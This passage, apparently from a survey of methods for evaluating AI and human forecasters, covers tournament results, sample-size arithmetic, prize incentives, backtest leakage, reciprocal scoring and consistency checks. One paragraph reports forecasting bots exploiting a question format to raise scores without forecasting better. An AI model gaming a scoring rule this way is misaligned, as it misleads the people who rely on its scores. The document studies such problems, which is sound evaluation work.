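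Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the top ten. Panels of language models likewise don't necessarily become more accurate when weaker models join. The software around the model has also become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that gave o3 a news summary and a standard prompt came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best bot of this kind came 18th.

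### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuously running benchmark with questions only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). A program generates the other half from regularly updated data (for example, whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record in a month). The two halves carry equal weight in the overall score.

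In 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, even though it was shown human forecasts from the source sites. Karger and colleagues also found that models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to forecast better, with a correlation of −0.68 between rating and Brier score. So Chatbot Arena votes carried some information about accuracy, at least among the 17 models of that time.

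New systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. On the generated questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did. It can then compare two forecasters who never answered the same question by using others who answered questions in common with each of them. Arena uses a similar method to rate models that have never been compared directly.

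In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary results on the generated questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute said the evidence fitted parity better than an AI lead, because many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

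Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had kept improving while the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024. The institute had acknowledged that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids this problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions within days of each other, and it also found their performance very close. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AI systems and skilled human forecasters are roughly equal on this kind of question, although their exact order is unknown.

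### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores is 0.01, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. With n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2 / √n. For a measured difference of 0.01 to be significant at the usual 5% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so:

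n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,537

Even with that many questions, the organisers would miss the difference about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. They would need about 3,100 questions to detect it four times out of five. Forecasters who usually think alike are easier to separate, because the gap between their scores varies less from one question to the next. If that gap has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 questions would be enough for significance.

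Related questions further increase the number of questions needed, because a single event, such as a surprise election result, can decide several of them. If questions come in groups of five and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed triples (1 + 4 × 0.5) to about 4,600. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

Real tournaments are far smaller. In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions, which was enough to estimate the gap between them only to within 3.6 points either way. With the same spread in scores, Metaculus would need about 800 questions to confirm a gap of 1.25 points and nearly 19,000 to confirm one of 0.26. But a gap of 0.26 is like the difference between saying 70% and 70.2%, which would hardly matter to anyone using the forecasts.

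ForecastBench has many questions for its AI systems but few for its human benchmark. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that the superforecasters' score on market questions came from 57 resolved questions. They beat the market price by 0.017 on average, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The AI system ranks higher, but almost any order is compatible with these numbers.

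### Winning without forecasting better

In a short tournament, the best forecaster often loses. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event faced a noisier rival whose score was about 6.5% worse. Over 50 questions, the rival won 24% of the time. When hundreds of bots enter, the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good, as with the company that enters 20 copies of one model on Arena. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nonetheless compared such results to exhibition matches.

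Prizes can make forecasters misreport their beliefs even when the scoring rule is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people competing for one prize by forecasting a single event. One thinks the event is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score gets worse.

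Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results by modelling both the games and what his rivals were likely to submit, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had a similar incentive to aim for a top finish, since the top 2% won a title and a paid trip to a conference.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner can always make honesty the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is:

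½ × (1 + rival's Brier score − own Brier score)

If her rival reports 90%, the woman who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%. With a single event, the winner is decided almost by chance. With many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which makes the most accurate forecaster increasingly likely to win. Ordinary contests may also be less distorted than the example suggests. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, a 2024 analysis, finds that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither is sure how the contest will turn out.

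A forecaster can also do well by borrowing someone else's judgment. Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard see the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

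Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, so most entrants would have done better by copying it. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Only the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, and Cassi's system stood out as better than the market, and neither result would count as significant after correcting for the testing of 527 entries. Organisers who show forecasters a price should therefore report how much each forecaster improves on it.

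A few bot makers have exploited the question format. Metaculus lets forecasters spread probability over a range of numbers, but some questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers. These makers' bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better idea of how many aircraft Airbus would deliver. People had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

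The greatest limitation is that organisers need questions about events that resolve soon and can be described exactly, and those may not be the events that people most need forecasts about. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus series for asking about podcast rankings. Bots have an advantage when they can quickly look up past figures and work out how often something usually happens. De Neufville thinks this kind of analysis can replace much of what people do by judgment, but he argues that a single probability is of little use to someone making a decision, who needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it.

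Rewriting a question so that it will resolve can also change what it measures. A research director who wants to know whether a plan is worth pursuing could ask forecasters whether it will lead to a paper at NeurIPS within two years. That question would have a clear answer, but the answer would depend on reviewing committees, which often disagree.

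## Scoring forecasts before or without an outcome

Evaluators cannot check a forecast about 2040 against the outcome until 2040. If they need a score sooner, they can ask models about past events, or about near-term events that bear on the distant one. They can also score a forecast against other people's forecasts, which requires no outcome.

### Forecasting the past

In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, asks a model to forecast later events as if they were still in the future, and scores the answers immediately. The score measures forecasting skill only if the model has no information about what happened. That information can leak through the model's training data, its search results, or the choice of questions.

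A model that finished training in 2025 was probably trained on text reporting who won the 2024 US election, so its "forecast" of that election would be recall. Evaluators therefore prefer questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its developer says the training data end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that these dates are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date of their meeting as 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the prospect of a visit in October, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

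Search is harder to control. Forecasting systems usually look up news, and in a backtest the evaluator limits the search to pages from before the chosen date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even when the pages are old, their ranking can reveal later events because it comes from today's search engine. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently shows the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

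A backtest question can also give away its answer if its deadline hasn't passed. The evaluator can score it only if something has already settled it, so the date of the test can reveal the outcome. For example, a forecaster in 2021 could sensibly have been asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest, a model given the date can infer that she died before then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. Evaluators can prevent this by using only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test whichever way they turned out.

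Questions written from old news reports have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set.

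A backtest can also reward a lucky bet. Many questions about US politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A model that picked a winner and answered every question as if that candidate would win had about an even chance of an excellent score, while a model that allowed for both results could only score moderately well.

### Measuring the leak

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage in the reasons that models give for their forecasts. They split each explanation into separate claims and looked up the earliest date on which anyone could have known each one. They then weighted each claim by how much the forecast changed, on average, when the model could see it. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that falls on claims from after the forecast date. They tested three models on 2,769 questions:

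| Questions | No search | Date-filtered search | Search, with late claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved before the models' cutoffs | 1.0–5.2% | 4.7–13.1% | 0.8–1.8% |
| Resolved after the models' cutoffs | 0.2–0.6% | 16.7–18.5% | 2.7–4.2% |

The models could not have learned the outcomes in the second row during training, so the leakage there must have come from the search results, despite the date filter. On the older questions, removing the late claims cut leakage by 83–89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But this method can find only leaks that appear in the written explanation, so it would miss a forecast based on a memorized outcome if the explanation gave other reasons.

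Evaluators more often look for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score relative to a human crowd. The models legitimately knew more about the period just after their training ended, and this produced the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can distinguish such knowledge from leakage without outside information.

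One way to estimate leakage is to compare the tested model with a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's lead over the crowd shrinks by 0.06 between the older and newer questions, and the second model's lead shrinks by 0.04. The second model's loss must come from its knowledge going stale, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.02, which the evaluator adds to the tested model's Brier score on the older questions. This works only if both models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate. Evaluators can also look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, which suggests leakage because memorised outcomes stop there, while legitimate knowledge fades gradually.

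Even a partial memory can distort a score a great deal. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the benefit of remembering the outcome perfectly. In general, if the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the score improves by:

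honest Brier score × w × (2 − w)

To test these methods on a known amount of leakage, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same articles, except that only the first copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The gain from sixteen articles was larger than the gap of 0.026 between superforecasters and the best model in ForecastBench's 2024 results. Leakage helped most on the questions the model found hardest. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

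Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among commercial models. GPT-5.5's advantage over related models, whose forecasts ForecastBench had recorded before the outcomes were known, dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with different models gave a smaller drop that was not significant. The size of the leakage is also uncertain, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true leakage in the experiment with two copies. They found no significant leakage in the other models, but most of these tests could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.05.

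Finance researchers have tried other checks. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes tests that hide company names and dates so a model cannot recall how a particular share performed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much a model has memorised about a company from how much this affects its forecasts, since a model may remember an outcome without using it.

### Models with a fixed knowledge date

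Developers can keep a model's training data from leaking outcomes by using only text written before a chosen date. Felix Drinkall and colleagues released a series of such models in 2024, each with a different end date. In principle, an evaluator could ask a model whose training text ends in 1990 about the world of 2015 and score its 25-year forecast immediately. Researchers could use several such models to test whether a forecasting technique, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, works over long periods.

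These models cannot show how well a current model forecasts. Their training has to end before the earliest question in the test, which, as Zhang and Stadie point out, leaves them too out of date to stand in for a leading model. A model limited to text from before 1990 would also have far less to learn from. Later editions of old books, or pages with the wrong date, could introduce facts from after the cutoff. The evaluator also chooses the questions with hindsight. Asking a 1990 model how many people will use the World Wide Web in 2015 reveals that the web will matter.

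### Near-term questions about distant events

A health ministry that wants to test forecasts about nurses in 2040 could start with how many students will begin nursing courses next year. Forecasters can estimate in advance how much the answer would tell them. Suppose a forecaster gives some distant event a 10% chance. She thinks a near-term question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, in which case she would raise her forecast to 30%. If it resolves no, she would lower it to 5%. The value of the question is the average squared change in her forecast:

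0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01

She expects the answer to improve her Brier score on the distant event by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.08. A question equally likely to move her forecast to 12% or 8% would be worth only 0.0004, one twenty-fifth as much.

This calculation's weakness is that the 30% and the 5% are themselves forecasts about the distant event, and nobody can check them yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest rewarding forecasters for predicting how informative other forecasters will find a question. That measures whether forecasters agree about a question's value, and they could agree and still be wrong. Karger and colleagues also accept that the gains from their proposals may be limited to the next one to five years.

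Even if a question is informative about 2040, the people who forecast it best may not be the best at forecasting 2040. Evidence on this is scarce. A study published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score, and that agencies may stop reliably measuring the figures being forecast.

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasters by the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect sorting scores 1. *Exploring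 the limits on Meliorism*, their related paper, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew on longer-range forecasts, so a five-year test would have underrated them. They had no advantage in forecasting border changes.

These results don't show that people can forecast 25 years ahead in general. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, and they suspect the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. The score also doesn't measure whether the probabilities were too high or too low. A forecaster who gave a 4% chance to every country that went on to build nuclear weapons, and 1% to all the others, would score a perfect 1.

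The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity was partly meant to test whether short-term accuracy goes with particular views about the long term, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the near-term questions that have resolved, but the median expert had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion had hardly moved either side. The two groups' similar near-term scores give no reason to prefer either figure.

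Superforecasters and experts were less evenly matched on AI alone. Superforecasters had given the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The writer Benjamin Todd found the same ordering when he scored later forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by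 September.

AI researchers could be badly wrong too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

The near-term record is only weak evidence that the experts' distant forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the superforecasters'. Much of it reflects a single surprise, that AI progress sped up after 2024, and anyone who expected that would have done well on nearly every question. The choice of questions also matters, because questions about benchmarks would favour people who expect rapid change, while questions about employment might favour sceptics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a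 median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, also published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

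### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with the judgment of skilled forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If everyone expects the other team to research a question carefully and answer well, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

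Other outcomes are possible. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number, they have to do it too if they want to win.

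Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten figures for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes were drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better:

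| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range given |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, people who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as those who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse when the score covered the whole range of values each person considered plausible. However, the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so they had a reason to predict real outcomes. The experiment didn't test questions that nobody can resolve, where both groups would have only each other's forecasts to aim for.

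In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues specified immediate introduction because governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate when a pandemic is bad. Without that condition, a forecaster might expect more deaths with a mandate even if she thought it would save lives.

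The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They agreed much better with each other than with what happened. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates in the same way. Later studies broadly supported the low ranking of limits on large gatherings, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the most effective single policy. Some of the two teams' agreement may have come from reading the same epidemiological models and news.

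The method rewards people for guessing what respected forecasters will say, even when they think those forecasters are wrong. In 2025, someone who foresaw a score of 94% on FrontierMath would have earned more by entering a figure below Todd's 32%. Karger and colleagues argue that people have little reason to expect bias from a team with a strong record, but the forecasters with the strongest general records were among the least accurate on AI progress. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by 15% on average.

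Like peer prediction, reciprocal scoring gives no credit for knowledge that only one person has. A forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

### Markets that settle themselves

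An ordinary prediction market pays traders according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to the final forecast instead. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the final one is r, your payment is:

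r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose you raise the forecast from 50% to 70%. You earn 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and lose 0.17 if it ends at 40%. Your best report is the final forecast you expect, so the market's design has to make that expectation match your own belief about the question.

If people were paid for matching the next person's forecast, you could earn more by exaggerating to make the next person more confident, because two confident forecasts that roughly agree earn more than two hesitant ones that agree exactly. When many people with their own information come after you, they dilute your influence on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far your expectation of the final forecast can differ from your own belief. For example, if each participant has a private clue about a yes-or-no question that is right between 72% and 90%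 of the time, the difference is at most about 2.2 × 0.9ᵏ with k later participants, or about one percentage point with 50. If some clues were right only 66% of the time, guaranteeing the same limit would take about 100 later participants.

With enough later participants, honest reporting is an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and nobody is paid, which makes copying unattractive. As in other forms of peer prediction, participants could still all swap yes and no in their reports.

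The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and are indifferent to risk. It also assumes that their clues are independent of one another given the true answer. If everyone, including the final forecaster, has read the same mistaken report, participants who repeat the mistake will be rewarded for it. Language models seem especially likely to violate this assumption because their forecasting errors are closely related, and copies of one model would not provide independent clues.

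Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiment. The closest real case is a market, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. However, the case is not much help because the traders had placed their bets expecting to be paid according to the real results.

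## Checking whether answers fit together

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five points has also won by at least one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Either number could be sensible on its own, and the mistake shows only when the two are compared. An evaluator can check forecasts for 2040 the same way, as well as answers to questions that nobody will ever settle.

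Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to test models that outperform people, since no human could mark their answers. They found contradictions in all three kinds of judgment they tried. A leading chess engine gave opposing evaluations of mirror-image positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse again, although a record can only improve. A language model deciding on bail released one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

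The bail test shows how to check moral judgments without an agreed answer. People who disagree about whether a defendant should go free can still agree that an extra felony shouldn't help him. But someone has to choose that rule, whereas the rule about winning margins follows from logic. The bail test is fair only if the chosen rule is right.

### The main checks

In the table, P(A) is the probability a forecaster gives to A. In most of the examples, A is a shortage of nurses in 2040 and B is a rise in nurses' pay before then.

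| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% for a shortage, 60% for no shortage |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 50% for "a shortage of nurses", 60% for "too few nurses" |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 40% for a shortage of at least 20,000, 30% for at least 10,000 |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 50% for a shortage, 50% for a pay rise, 55% for both |
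| Conditional probability | P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A and B) | 50% for a pay rise, 40% for a shortage if pay rises, 30% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | 60% for a shortage, 50% for a pay rise, 40% for a shortage if pay rises, 70% if it doesn't |

In the conditional example, the chance of both should be half of 40%, or 20%. In the expected-evidence example, the forecaster gives a pay rise a 50% chance, so her overall forecast should be 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%. The forecaster who expected the answer to a near-term question to move her forecast from 10% to either 30% or 5% passes this check, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% is 10%.

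Evaluators normally ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. They also need many related questions, which language models can write. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used one model to write the questions and another to reject sets that did not have the intended logical relationship. It also ranked possible combinations by relevance, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production.

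### Contradictions as guaranteed profits

Evaluators can use betting losses as a common unit for comparing a failed negation check with a failed conditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election and is willing to bet at those odds. A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, promising to pay $1 if that party wins. The bettor takes in $1.20, pays out at most $1, and makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind this test: a Dutch book against a forecaster exists if and only if the forecaster's probabilities don't fit together.

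Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. In their version, the bettor replaces the forecaster's probability f with a new one, p. The bettor then receives ln(p / f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)) if it doesn't, which is a loss when the change was in the wrong direction. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

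−2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

If an event is given a probability of 50% and its negation 60%, the square roots are √0.2 = 0.447 and √0.3 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the bettor's profit is about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. The bettor gets it by lowering the event's probability from 50% to 44.9% and its negation's from 60% to 55.1%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.107 on the first change and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

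Paleka and colleagues chose 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. A forecaster who says 50% and 51% would lose about 0.0001, so small random differences between answers don't count as failures. The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who says 89% and 1% misses a total of 100% by ten points and would lose about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because the 89% answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, which is eleven times the 1% the forecaster gave.

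### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency would be a useful proxy if forecasters who contradict themselves less also forecast better. To find out, Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions whose outcomes the researchers knew but the models did not. They took 242 questions from forecasting sites and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores. A positive number means forecasters who contradicted themselves more were less accurate.

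| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, but the negation check gave misleading results on one of them. The sample was small, with eight models run with and without written reasoning, and all of them are now old. Paleka and colleagues also excluded any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%.

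A more serious difficulty is that models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The same models' error rates on MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. By the betting measure, all ten checks together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, predicted it better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

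Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on stock returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them. A computer then searched for the most profitable set of bets across all 14 answers, which can expose contradictions that no check on two or three answers would reveal. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the two combined 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. A bettor who bought the separate ranges and sold the combined one, staking a third of a unit on each, would make a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 units.

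The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Contradictions also separated the models more clearly than outcomes did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. Consistency checks could therefore suit evaluators who can't gather the thousands of questions that a forecasting tournament may need.

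The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of newer and generally more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so consistency is not just a matter of general ability. But daily stock returns are an unusual subject. Hardly anyone can forecast them much better than by quoting how often returns usually fall in each range, so careless arithmetic may account for most of the difference between good and bad forecasts. On a question about nuclear policy, careless arithmetic would probably matter less than a poor understanding of the subject.

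How the evaluator asks can matter as much as which model answers. Andrews and Sarkar added notes to their questions that should have made no difference, and some made GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times less coherent. Even a remark that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning significantly increased incoherence. The notes with the largest effects expressed optimism about the stock or gave a gut feeling of 70%. Adding the company's name and a recent headline also led to more contradictions, even though a forecaster might reasonably want that information. When they asked about all 14 events in one message, the contradictions almost disappeared. The model could evidently give consistent answers, but it did not work out the related answers when it saw only one question.

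### Contradictions within one model

Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem that better models do better on every test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the same probability by two routes. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One question asks directly for the chance of closure. Others ask how likely it is that one source, the Gazette, is careful, and how likely closure would be if the Gazette were careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

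0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This is the expected-evidence check, except that the model has to infer how careful the Gazette is. Potash generated the problems from known probabilities, so he could measure contradictions and errors separately.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its indirect ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a forecast near 50%. All seven models were nearly consistent on simple problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest on problems that described the evidence with words such as "usually" and required the model to combine several linked claims, which are closer to how people ask for judgment.

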